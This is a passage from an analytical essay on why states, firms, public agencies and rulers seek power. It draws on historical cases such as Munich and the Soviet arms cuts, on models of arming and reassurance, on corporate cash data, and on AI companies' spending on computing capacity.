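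The result depends on the assumption that dominance brings a 99 per cent chance of surviving each later decade. If the chance were only 92 per cent, perhaps because of rebellions, staying would still be better after ten decades, and even after fifteen. Wolfers's warning that a world ruler would come to fear threats from within is therefore a reason to doubt the 99 per cent figure. The calculation also counts only the state's survival, so a government that cares about its citizens' lives would have to take account of those lost in the war.

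A state that tries to cross this stretch can make it less dangerous. Fiammenghi listed three ways: hiding its aims, as Hitler did when he claimed that Germany's were limited; appealing to an ideology or culture that others admire, as Rome did; and paying rivals not to resist. His main example of payment was American aid to Western Europe after 1945, which helped the United States lead the region without provoking it. But he thought payments could backfire, because rivals know that a dominant state will no longer need to pay them. They should therefore get more nervous as the state approaches dominance, and may turn on it just when it has spent the money.

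### The historical cases

Fiammenghi used the curve to reconcile cases that other scholars had treated as evidence for rival theories. When the United States bought Louisiana in 1803 and went on expanding, it was weak enough for every gain to make it safer. Britain and Russia came out of the Napoleonic Wars as Europe's two strongest powers, and both then showed restraint. He argued that they were near the security threshold and had just seen from Napoleon's example how risky it was to go past it. He gave the same explanation for Britain's decision not to intervene in the American Civil War.

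His cases of falling security are more striking. France was the strongest power in 1807, but its security was increasingly at risk. In 1887, Bismarck's agreements protected Germany. By 1908 Germany was much stronger but less safe, because Britain, France and Russia had aligned with one another. Its overseas empire was small and cheap to run, so the cost of empire can't explain the change.

His examples for the last part of the curve were Macedonia, Rome, and the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Writing in 2011, he thought the United States had passed the absolute threshold, largely by accident, and that other states had not combined against it because they could not have succeeded. He thought China was moving toward the security threshold.

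These cases illustrate the curve but hardly test it. He placed them on the curve by general historical judgment, without calculating what share of military resources Britain held in 1815 or the United States in 1803. Some of the states' behaviour could also have other explanations. Britain, for example, may have taken no territory on the continent after 1815 because it didn't want any.

Other historians and political scientists doubt that states combine against the strong as often as realists suppose. Paul Schroeder found that many states sided with France during the Napoleonic Wars. Fiammenghi replied that counting states is the wrong method, because Austria, Britain and Russia had far more effect on whether France survived than Denmark and Saxony did. This is a good reply for that period, but it requires us to decide which states matter, and it is tempting to do that after seeing who won.

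Levy and Thompson also found the most awkward evidence when they turned from land powers to sea powers in 2010. Coalitions rarely formed against the leading naval power, and became even less likely as it grew stronger. Fiammenghi set these data aside because Levy and Thompson counted Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers, although neither came close to dominating anyone. That objection may be fair for Portugal, but what frightens neighbours may still be an army that can march into their capital. If so, a state's total share of military resources is the wrong thing to measure.

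Another weakness is that the curve rules out very little. Fiammenghi held that a state past the security threshold may rationally retreat, stay put or press on, so almost anything it does is consistent with the theory. He had criticised realists for having one theory that predicts balancing and another that predicts lasting dominance, so that either outcome confirms realism. His own theory is less open to this criticism because it predicts where each outcome should occur, but only if someone fixes the thresholds in advance. He recognised this and warned against moving a threshold whenever states don't behave as expected.

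He also doubted that the curve applies everywhere. He would have drawn a flat line for the European states of his day, since none of them expected the others to invade, and he thought nuclear weapons might also change the curve's shape.

### Arms that make peace less attractive

Herz argued that states arm because they don't know what others want. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) showed that arming can be wasteful and dangerous even when states know each other's aims.

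In his model, two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter an attack or take territory, and also give it more say over other disputed issues. Both states would be better off if they agreed to arm less, but they can cut their arms only so far as neither gains a reason to attack (the "war constraint"). Resources spent on arms for deterrence can't be used for other things, so a heavily armed state gets less out of peace. It then has less to lose by going to war, and its neighbour needs more arms to deter it.

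A simpler example with invented numbers shows the loop. States A and B each have an income of 100 a year and pay for their arms out of it. If they fight, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined arms. The winner gets an income of 140 a year after war damage and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

| A's arms | Value of peace to A | A attacks if its chance of winning is above | Arms B needs to deter A |
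|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 64% | 6 |
| 20 | 80 | 57% | 15 |
| 30 | 70 | 50% | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 43% | 53 |

When A has 10 units of arms, B can deter it with fewer. When A has 40, B needs 53, and at that point B would get only 47 a year from peace but can expect 80 from war, so B attacks. If either side goes above 30, peace can't last, although both know exactly what the other wants and neither has changed its mind about anything. (The example leaves out sudden build-ups and the other disputed issues, which give states reasons not to disarm completely.)

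In their argument over how much power a state needs, Waltz and Mearsheimer usually write as if the only danger lay in how others see the state. In Fearon's model, a state's arms also change what it would gain by fighting, so a neighbour who knows everything about the state still has good reason to worry.

Trager (2024) extended the model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Using a model of two states and some historical examples, the paper argues that a greater advantage for attack can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, which challenges the common belief that the world is always worse off when attack has the advantage. If this is right, Jervis's table is a guide to how strongly states will feel threatened, but not always to how well they will end up.

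A published correction to the 2018 article states another result more precisely. When the states compete over other issues and choose their arms at the same time, the other state tends to arm more if one state comes to value territory more. Fearon saw a parallel with David Lake's argument that democracies may be "powerful pacifists", with strong armed forces and little interest in conquest. Similarly, in the simple example, if A has 20 units of arms and comes to value victory at 160 instead of 140, B needs 20 units to deter it instead of 15. The change in A's goals explains B's extra arms, since B's own goals have stayed the same.

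## Telling the motives apart by what an actor does

Each state in Fearon's model knows what the other wants, but real governments have to guess. The size of a rival's arsenal is a poor guide to its motive, because all three motives lead an actor to accumulate power.

An actor's stated motive may not be its real one. Wolfers cited Hermann Göring as reportedly saying that leaders can always win the people over by telling them they are under attack. A government that wants conquest therefore has a reason to call its aim defence. Even governments with more innocent aims may hide them. Chadefaux (2009), in *Negotiating Power*, argued that states conceal or misrepresent their power and preferences because rivals could exploit the truth in later bargaining. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, suggested that a state that is bad at evaluating its own policies may also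 deceive itself, first justifying greedy actions by its insecurity and then coming to believe the justification.

### What to watch for

We can learn more from how an actor responds when its circumstances change. Russell's test of whether the goal or the wish for power came first works this way. So do the laboratory experiments, though experimenters can remove a participant's other reasons for wanting power, which nobody can do with a government.

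| What changes | Power as a means | Power as a reserve | Power as an end in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor reaches its goal or drops it | Stops, and may sell what it has | Keeps what protects its other goals | Carries on, often with a new goal |
| It learns how much it needs, or gets a guarantee it trusts | Changes little | Cuts its holdings | Changes little |
| Power becomes dearer | Looks for a substitute, or gives up if the goal isn't worth the new price | Holds a little less, or gives up | Holds less, perhaps much less |
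| Someone offers it the outcome without the power | Accepts | Accepts if it trusts the offer to last | Refuses, or asks for the power too |
| Someone offers it power that doesn't help with the outcome | Declines | Accepts if the power might be useful later | Accepts, and may pay for it |

The island governments might offer to build the hospitals if the shipowner gives up her port leases, which would give her the outcome without the power. A distant country where she will never build anything might invite her to chair its harbour board, a position that would give her power but would not help get the hospitals built.

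Each of these tests can fail, and the price test can mislead badly, because an actor's response to a price rise mostly shows how fast the value of extra power falls rather than why the actor wants it. Suppose that the price of a unit of power doubles from 1 to 2 in the earlier model. An actor that needs exactly 100 units for a goal worth 1,000 still buys 100. If its need has a spread of 10, it buys 124 instead of 127. An actor that also likes power for itself, and values the next unit at $500/P$, buys 250 instead of 500. An onlooker might well decide that this last actor cares least about power, but it could give up half because it didn't need more than about 130 units for its goal. An actor with a limitless goal and diminishing returns also cuts back by about half, from 950 units to 450, even though it doesn't value power for itself.

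Whether an actor stops at its goal isn't a good test of its motive if its gains keep giving it new things to protect, as Britain's did on the way to India. Jervis added that a growing power can't back down from a minor dispute as a small country could, because others would see that as weakness.

A guarantee tests an actor's motive only if the actor believes it. Jervis thought that Japan expanded into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to secure supplies for wartime, and that an international authority able to guarantee access to those supplies would have removed this motive. No such authority existed, so nobody could find out how much of Japan's expansion a guarantee would have prevented.

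Offering an actor the outcome without the power is also an ambiguous test of its motive. An actor that wants only the outcome may refuse because it expects the other side to break its word, while one that loves power may accept for now and seek the power later. Almost any power is useful for something, so an actor that takes the chair of a distant harbour board may just be preparing for future needs.

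### Greedy states and frightened ones

Governments often need to know whether a rival is expanding because it is afraid or because it wants more than safety. Glaser called states that want more than safety "greedy" and the rest "not-greedy". He admitted that these terms were awkward, but the usual ones were worse. A "status quo" state may start a war to protect what it has, and people call a state "expansionist" whatever its reason for expanding.

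Greedy and insecure states call for different policies. According to Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, the standard advice is to deter a greedy rival. An insecure rival is harder to deal with, because arms meant to deter it may frighten it further. One standard model assumes a rival that is greedy but secure, and the other assumes one that is insecure but not greedy. In his 1992 article, Glaser argued that these models left out an important case, the state that is both greedy and insecure. Each trait is also a matter of degree. Threats may alarm a state with both traits and concessions may tempt it, so its reaction to either will be hard to interpret.

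A state that is greedy in this sense may want power as a means, as when it wants its neighbour's oil to pay for hospitals, or as an end, as when it simply enjoys ruling its neighbour. Correctly identifying a state as greedy therefore doesn't tell an observer which of these motives it has. A security-seeking state usually wants power both as a means and as a reserve.

In an article for GW Research (2011), Glaser wrote that American hawks during the Cold War thought the Soviet Union was determined to change the existing order, while doves thought it was largely insecure and reacting to threatening American policies. Both sides expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles, so seeing it do so could not show which side was right.

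A state that wants only safety may also look greedy because it is trying to become much stronger than its rivals. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, argued that it has a further reason to do so if some great powers act recklessly, because it can't rely on deterring them or on allies who may act foolishly themselves. He thought it should even consider a preventive war against a rising rival. If he is right, we can infer little about a state's motive from its attempt to become the strongest power.

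Beliefs about motives can also explain why states don't respond to a rival's power. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, agreed that after the Cold War the United States was too strong for others to combine against it, but added that Western Europe and Japan were also confident it had no hostile intentions toward them.

### Concessions that a greedy state would not make

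A concession reassures an observer only to the extent that a greedy state would not have made it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival wants only security, and the rival then scraps some tanks. If a security-seeker would do this 90 per cent of the time and a greedy state 80 per cent of the time, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent. If a greedy state would do it 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 79 per cent.

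The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this idea. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests the theory. In the model, two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is greedy. In Yoder and Haynes's version, both states get 0 if neither cooperates, and a state that cooperates when the other doesn't is exploited and loses 1. A security-seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other state, while a greedy state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other.

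The first meeting's payoffs are multiplied by a number $\alpha$, which sets its stakes relative to the second's. If $\alpha$ is very small, a greedy state will cooperate at first so that it can cheat when more is at stake. If $\alpha$ is too large, even a security-seeker won't risk cooperating. In Kydd's useful case, $\alpha$ is between these extremes, and security-seekers cooperate while greedy states don't.

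To find that range, let $t$ be the chance that the other state is a security-seeker, and suppose that only security-seekers cooperate at the first meeting. A security-seeker that cooperates can expect $t(2\alpha+2)-(1-t)\alpha$. If it refuses, the other will take it for greedy and refuse to cooperate at the second meeting, so it can expect only $t\alpha$. A greedy state can expect $2t\alpha$ if it shows its hand at once, and $t(\alpha+2)-(1-t)\alpha$ if it pretends. For any $t$ below one-half, both kinds of state behave as supposed when

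$$2t \le \alpha \le \frac{2t}{1-2t}.$$

| Chance that the other state is a security-seeker | Smallest first stake that a greedy state won't fake | Largest first stake that a security-seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Kydd concluded that genuine security-seekers can always reassure each other, however little trust they start with. The formula supports this, but when trust starts at 5 per cent, the first stake has to be between 10 and 11 per cent of the second. A government that can only guess at both numbers could easily fall outside that range. Offensive realists call this a "Goldilocks problem" and think that conditions are rarely just right.

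When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, intermediate stakes helped security-seekers recognise each other, as Kydd predicted. But the players cooperated much less often than the theory implies. Even the most credible concessions left them quite uncertain, and low initial trust made reassurance substantially harder. Mearsheimer goes further, denying that states can signal their intentions in any meaningful way, although he states this in his 2011 article without arguing for it.

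A concession also has to be something a state can visibly give up. Chadefaux showed that a rising state can avoid a war by surrendering some of the capabilities that would make it stronger later, but this may fail if those capabilities are indivisible or intangible. For example, a government can blow up a missile in front of inspectors, but its engineers will still know how to build another.

### The Soviet reductions of 1987 to 1990

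In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and it let American inspectors watch. It also gave up some of its military's most advanced systems. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton single out the Oka, a missile whose range, by Soviet figures, was too short for the treaty to cover.

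A greedy state might still have signed the INF Treaty. *Will the INF Treaty do any good*, in the London Review of Books, put the remaining arsenals at some 13,800 American strategic warheads and more than ten thousand Soviet ones, enough to devastate most of the northern hemisphere. Both countries would also save the money they had planned to spend on more of the banned missiles. The signing therefore gave a sceptic in 1987 reason to become only slightly less sceptical.

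Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988 was better evidence of Soviet motives. He promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men within two years and asked for nothing in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units equipped for assault river crossings. The cuts removed forces the Soviet Union would have wanted for an invasion of West Germany, whereas a state that was only short of money would have chosen whichever cuts saved the most.

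In January 1989 the new American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over, and suspected that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance. But later that year the Soviet Union let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 it accepted a united Germany inside NATO. A state that still hoped to dominate Europe would be unlikely to do either.

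Size alone doesn't explain why Americans came to believe these signals. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 1.2 million men, more than twice as many as in 1988. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied how American policymakers read nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. Bowen judged that they were wrong about the 1956 cut, right about the 1988 one, and right about five of the nine overall.

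Bowen argues that policymakers look for leaders who risk their own political position, for example by going against the army, since other leaders can leave the population to suffer if a gesture fails. This fits 1988 well, when Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, gave up his post as Gorbachev announced the cuts. But Bowen studied only nine cases, and had to decide what the Soviet leaders had intended before calling an American judgment right or wrong.

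By 1990 observers could reasonably infer that Gorbachev's government did not mean to attack Western Europe, but it was much less clear why the Soviet Union had held so much power before. Hawks could say that American pressure had made that power too hard for a greedy state to sustain. Doves could say that a frightened state had learned that it had less to fear. Or perhaps the biggest change was in the leadership, since Gorbachev wanted to reform the economy and saw little use for tank divisions in Hungary. The Soviet military cuts alone don't show which explanation is right, and each may be partly true.

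Gorbachev's restraint also couldn't show what later leaders would want. Jervis had warned ten years earlier that decision makers can't bind their successors, however committed they are to the status quo. The treaty lasted until 2019, and Gassert, Geiger and Wentker trace its history in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. By then Washington had accused Russia of building a banned missile, the 9M729. According to New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts*, a former American official's account, Moscow first denied working on any new missile, then admitted this one existed but said its range was too short to break the treaty.

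### Prague, March 1939

In September 1938 Hitler claimed to want only self-determination for the roughly three million Germans of the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia. He called the region his last territorial demand in Europe and said he wanted no Czechs. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let him have it. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, brought home a declaration, signed by Hitler, that their two peoples wished never to go to war with each other again. By Kydd's standard the signature was no evidence of Hitler's motives, because a greedy leader would have lost nothing by signing.

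On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, and the next day Hitler declared a protectorate over the Czech lands. On 17 March Chamberlain asked in a speech whether this was a step towards an attempt to dominate the world by force. By the end of the month Britain had promised to help defend Poland.

Chamberlain was right to conclude that Hitler's stated goal of bringing Germans under German rule had not been his real one, or at least not his only one. Hitler had reached it in October and carried on, though it gave him no reason to rule seven million Czechs. Fear is not a convincing explanation either, because Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland, and France had just shown that it would not fight for the country.

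The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler had not planned the occupation and was reacting to Slovakia's breakaway from the Czechs. But in October 1938 Hitler had already ordered his armed forces to prepare to liquidate what was left of Czechoslovakia. Even if Taylor was right about the timing, a leader with limited aims would not have taken the opportunity.

An earlier test came at the start of September 1938, when the Czechoslovak president, Edvard Beneš, offered the Sudeten Germans nearly all the self-government they had demanded. This was close to offering them the outcome without the power. Their party broke off the talks within days. We now know that Hitler and the party's leader, Konrad Henlein, had agreed that it should always demand more than the Czechs could grant. At the time, people in London could have taken the refusal for ordinary distrust of a Czech promise.

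The Munich agreement revealed little about Hitler's motives, because it gave him the Sudeten fortifications as well as the people. He would have accepted it whether he wanted only the Sudeten Germans or wanted to conquer Europe. Britain could survive misjudging his aims. Jervis noted that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could likewise wait for an aggressor to make its intentions clear, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would be in grave danger by then. Czechoslovakia in 1938 could not safely wait either.

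The occupation of Prague was strong evidence of greed but didn't show what kind. Hitler had told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany needed living space, and the Czech lands brought him gold, the Škoda arms works and tanks that he later used against France. This fits seeking power as a means to further conquest. He also expected a larger war without knowing how large, so the tanks could have been a reserve. A man who simply enjoyed dominating other nations would have occupied Prague too. Chamberlain could guarantee Poland without knowing which motive Hitler had, but he would have needed to know the motive if he had still hoped to find an offer that Hitler would accept and keep to.

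## Firms, public agencies and rulers

Wolfers wrote mainly about states, but he added in a footnote to his 1951 article that no complete theory of international politics could ignore actors such as the Vatican and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The popes wanted a territory of their own so that no other government would have power over them, and in 1929 Pius XI accepted about 109 acres, roughly the least that would serve this purpose. The oil company, which later became BP, wanted much more power. Shafiee, who traces its operations between 1901 and 1954, argues that it kept complete control over profits, labour and production by turning political disputes into technical and economic calculations.

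The Vatican held land as a reserve, so some amount would have been enough. The company wanted control as a means to profit, and a company can always use more profit. Other organisations therefore seem to seek power for the same reasons as states. One complication is that the people who run an organisation often decide how much power to buy with somebody else's money.

### Cash as a reserve

Cash helps a company do nearly anything it might want, though it gives no direct control over anyone, and economists can measure it for thousands of firms. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*, studied publicly traded American firms from 1971 to 1994, excluding banks and utilities. Each of their 87,117 observations covered one firm in one year. The median firm held cash and easily sold securities worth 6.5 per cent of its other assets.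 The mean was 17 per cent, because some firms held far more.

If firms hold cash as a reserve, they should hold more when they face more risk or would find it harder to borrow. Opler and colleagues found both patterns. Firms held more cash if they were in industries with unsteady earnings or spent heavily on research, which outsiders find hard to value. Large firms and those with good credit ratings held less.

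The effect of risk was small, however. Their estimates imply that a firm in an industry at the 75th percentile for risk held between 5 and 14 per cent more cash than a similar firm in an industry at the 25th percentile. A firm that would otherwise have held 6.5 per cent would hold about 7 per cent. But when they compared each firm only with itself over time, firms held less cash when their industry's measured risk was higher. This may be because they measured risk over up to twenty years, so the measure was slow to reflect a new danger. All the characteristics in their main regressions together explained less than a quarter of the variation in cash.

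How firms used cash they already had is better evidence for the reserve motive. When a firm's cash ratio rose, it typically fell by about a quarter of that rise the next year, as if the firm had a target, though fluctuating profits could produce some of the same pattern. Firms with far more cash than the model predicted mostly lost the excess by covering operating losses, which is consistent with holding it as a reserve. Chrysler set an explicit limit in 1996, when it agreed, under pressure from the investor Kirk Kerkorian, to return any cash above $7.5 billion to its shareholders.

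Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, found that the average American industrial firm's cash rose from 10.5 per cent of its assets in 1980 to 23.2 per cent in 2006, enough to pay off all its debt. The causes they gave included riskier cash flows, smaller inventories and more research.

Graham and Leary (2017), in *The Evolution of Corporate Cash*, found that the rise in average cash holdings since 1980 came entirely from firms new to the stock market, which held more cash than earlier newcomers had. The rise is therefore not evidence that company managers had become more anxious.

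Taxes explain another large part of the increase. Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen (2019), in *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash*, used a confidential government survey to trace where multinational companies kept their cash. Between 1998 and 2008 the companies' domestic cash grew by a factor of 1.9 and the cash in their foreign subsidiaries by a factor of 5.4. The United States taxed foreign profits only when companies brought them home, so companies left them in places with low taxes. In 2008 Bermuda accounted for 1.1 per cent of the subsidiaries' sales but 9.9 per cent of their cash. Faulkender and colleagues estimated that falling foreign tax rates explained 79 per cent of the rise in foreign cash relative to assets. The reserve motive hardly explained foreign cash at all, though it explained domestic cash fairly well.

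The pandemic was a cleaner test because it frightened nearly every company but badly damaged only some. According to Singer and Yang (2025), in *Corporate Cash Accumulation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the median firm's cash rose from about 12 per cent of assets to more than 20 per cent by mid-2021. Firms of all kinds saved in 2020. In 2021, as vaccines spread and the worst fears faded, firms that could borrow easily began to reduce their cash, as we would expect of actors that learn they need less, while firms with poor access to loans kept adding to theirs.

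Singer and Yang think these firms were slow to notice that conditions had improved. Firms that had just seen lenders disappear may instead have decided they needed a larger reserve for next time. In airlines, hotels and other badly hit industries, firms with poor access to loans saved less than similar firms in other industries, presumably because they had to pay their bills.

Firms hold some of their cash for planned uses. The Kansas City Fed (2024) examined whether firms were hoarding cash and found that investment opportunities explained the largest part of their cash ratios. The kinds of assets a firm holds can help show whether it is saving for emergencies or for a new factory. According to *A Granular Look into Firms’ Cash Portfolios*, firms with strong precautionary motives choose safer securities that they can sell quickly.

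### Managers who build empires

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers tend to use spare money to enlarge firms beyond the size that is best for shareholders, because growth puts more resources under their control and usually raises their pay. His main example was the oil industry, which had more money than good projects after the price rises of the 1970s. Mobil bought the owner of a department-store chain, and Exxon went into office equipment.

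Opler and colleagues tested Jensen's argument, which implies that firms with too much cash will spend heavily. They found that such firms spent only slightly more than others on new projects and acquisitions. But they also reported Jarrad Harford's finding that cash-rich firms were more likely to buy other companies, often in unrelated industries, and that these purchases tended to lose money for shareholders. The results are compatible if most managers with spare cash keep it and a minority spend it badly.

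Cash-rich firms may also have unusual prospects, which makes comparisons with other firms uncertain. In 1994 Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer avoided this problem by studying eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits. The money did not improve the companies' business opportunities, so a manager working for the shareholders would have paid most of it out to them. Most of the managers instead kept it in the firm, and often spent it on acquisitions that turned out badly. The sample is very small, but the evidence leans towards Jensen's view.

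Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found nearly the opposite of empire-building in 2003. Several American states had passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which freed managers from one of the main threats to their jobs. The managers they studied opened fewer new plants, closed fewer old ones and paid their workers more, whereas empire-builders would have used this freedom to expand. Bertrand and Mullainathan called this a preference for the quiet life. It resembles the laboratory finding that people value freedom from interference more than power over others.

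Even managers who do build empires needn't love power very much. The shipowner pays for her own ships, but a manager who owns 5 per cent of a firm gets only 5 per cent of what it gains and bears only 5 per cent of what it spends. In the earlier model, an actor had no stopping point if each unit of power gave it pleasure worth more than the full price of 1. This manager has none if each unit gives her pleasure worth more than 0.05. The same pleasure would lead an actor paying the full price to buy less than one extra unit.

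An empire-building manager can expand only until lenders, directors or a hostile bidder stop her. The size of her empire is therefore better evidence of how closely they watch her than of how strongly she wants it.

### Officials and their budgets

Public officials don't own shares in their agencies, so we might expect them to put their own interests first even more than company managers do. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the American Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to get the largest budget they can. He listed what an official might want, including salary, reputation, power, patronage and an easy life, and thought that nearly everything on the list except the easy life grew with the budget.

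His argument also explains how they would get the money. Suppose a legislature values the first food inspection at almost 100, and each further inspection at 1 less than the one before. Each inspection costs 60. If the legislature knew this cost, it would buy 40 inspections, because each one after that would be worth less than 60. Those 40 are worth 3,200 in total and cost 2,400, so the public gains 800.

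But only the agency knows the cost. It offers 80 inspections for 4,800, and the legislature must accept the offer or have no inspections. Since 80 inspections are worth exactly 4,800, the legislature has no reason to refuse. The agency ends up twice as large as it should be, and the public loses its gain of 800.

This argument is weakest in assuming that nobody can amend or check the agency's offer. Legislatures hold hearings, employ auditors and cut budgets, and they can ask another agency what an inspection costs.

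The supposed rewards to officials are also doubtful. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that the growth of an American federal agency had little effect on what its employees earned. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, contains better evidence that officials ask for larger budgets than that they personally gain much from getting them. An official who believes in food inspection will also ask for more inspectors, so we can't tell from a request for money whether she wants power as a means or as an end.

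The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets, and would rather advise ministers in a small office than manage thousands of clerks. From 1988 the British government moved routine work out of the central departments and into separate agencies, which employed about three-quarters of civil servants by the late 1990s. Senior officials who wanted the largest possible budgets should have fought this hard, but many went along with it. Dunleavy's theory explains why, though ministers were determined to make the change and officials may have thought resistance was pointless.

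An agency can refuse new powers. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson described how J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for 48 years, resisted taking on drug enforcement because he feared it would corrupt his agents. Hoover kept files on politicians, so he did care about power, but he wanted an agency that nobody could interfere with, and a larger one with more scandals would have been easier to attack. Wilson thought many agency heads similarly put autonomy ahead of growth.

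Niskanen himself revised his theory in 1991, writing that officials probably try to maximise the part of the budget they can spend as they like, rather than the whole budget.

### Rulers who can't safely leave

A ruler who is deposed may lose his life, whereas a dismissed manager loses a salary. Samuel Doe took power in Liberia in a 1980 coup in which soldiers killed President William Tolbert, and rebels tortured and killed Doe ten years later. Fear of being killed can explain why rulers in this position hold on to power, even if they don't enjoy ruling.

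Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza assembled Archigos, a dataset of how the leaders of nearly every country since 1875 left office and what happened to them in the year after. The great majority of those removed by irregular means, such as a coup or a revolt, suffered exile, prison or death, while few of those who left by regular means, such as losing an election, did.

A ruler might take no pleasure in office and be just as happy in a safe retirement. Suppose he values safe retirement at 100 and prison or death at 0. If he thinks losing office carries a 5 per cent chance of prison or death, he would give up at most 5 to stay. If he thinks the chance is 80 per cent, he would give up as much as 80. These chances are invented, but they show how he could look obsessed with power in the second case even though his character is the same in both.

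Rulers bring some of this danger on themselves. Those who imprison their opponents and rob the treasury are more likely both to face a revolt and to suffer for it afterwards. Each opponent a ruler jails to keep himself safe is another enemy to fear when he leaves power, much as a state that arms itself can alarm a rival and end up needing more arms. So a man may seize power because he loves it and find ten years later that he can't safely give it up. This reverses Mill's explanation of the miser, because something the ruler wanted for itself becomes a means to survival.

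If fear keeps rulers in office, a guarantee of safety should persuade some of them to leave. Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990 after losing a referendum, but he kept command of the army for eight more years and then became a senator for life with immunity from prosecution. He kept this power as a reserve, but it did not prevent British police from arresting him in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, resigned in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria, but Nigeria agreed to hand him over in 2006. He is serving a fifty-year sentence for war crimes.

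Other rulers seem to have responded to Pinochet's arrest. Daniel Krcmaric found in 2018 that leaders responsible for atrocities had been about as willing as other leaders to go into exile before the arrest, but became much less willing afterwards. This is good evidence for the reserve motive, because the change affected mainly the leaders who had most to fear from a broken guarantee. It shows that many of them would have given up power for safety, even if they liked having it.

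Fear can also lead rulers to sacrifice other people's lives. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that some governments keep fighting a losing war because even a moderate defeat would mean their overthrow, so they have little more to lose by gambling on a great victory. He thought this explained why Germany's leaders did not lower their aims in the First World War as their prospects got worse.

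Fear of leaving office can't plausibly explain why many leaders of stable democracies run again whenever the law allows, because they can usually expect a pension and a book contract afterwards. They may have more bills to pass, or they may enjoy the job.

### Buying computing capacity

Companies building artificial intelligence have been buying huge amounts of computing capacity, and their executives' reasons sound like the reserve motive. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of being too slow was higher.

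According to the St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* (2026), Meta said in November 2025 that it would invest $600 billion in American infrastructure and jobs over three years, including data centres for AI. A month later, Microsoft announced $23 billion of new AI investments, mostly in India. A 2026 Tom's Hardware report put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for that year at about $725 billion, up 77 per cent on 2025. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

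Companies want part of the capacity as a means, to fill orders they already have, rather than as a reserve. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in October 2025 that customers wanted more computing than the company could supply, and that she expected the shortage to last at least until the following summer.

Beyond those orders, a company has to guess future demand, because a data centre takes a year or more to build. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta was building early to be ready for the most optimistic cases. If those took longer to arrive, he said, Meta could use the spare capacity in its existing business and build more slowly for a while.

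This is a sound argument for a large reserve if the spare capacity is useful. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and earns 3 if AI customers need it, and that demand averages 100 units with a spread of 50. The company should build about 122 units if idle ones are worthless, and about 142 if each idle unit can earn 0.5 in another use.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a less comfortable choice at a *New York Times* conference in December 2025. If Anthropic ordered too little capacity, it would have to turn customers away, but if it ordered too much, it might not be able to pay. Anthropic has no huge advertising business to cover the loss from a mistake. So building too little isn't always the greater risk, but executives who want shareholders to approve their spending have a reason to say it is, whatever their motive for spending.

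Rivalry is harder to separate from uncertainty about demand. Zuckerberg worried that if Meta moved too slowly, it would be out of position if very powerful AI arrived sooner than expected. In that case, the capacity Meta needs depends partly on how much its rivals build, and each company's purchases can raise the amount the others think they need. We could distinguish the two motives if every rival halved its plans. A company worried about falling behind could then build less, while one worried about unexpected demand would want at least as much capacity as before, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

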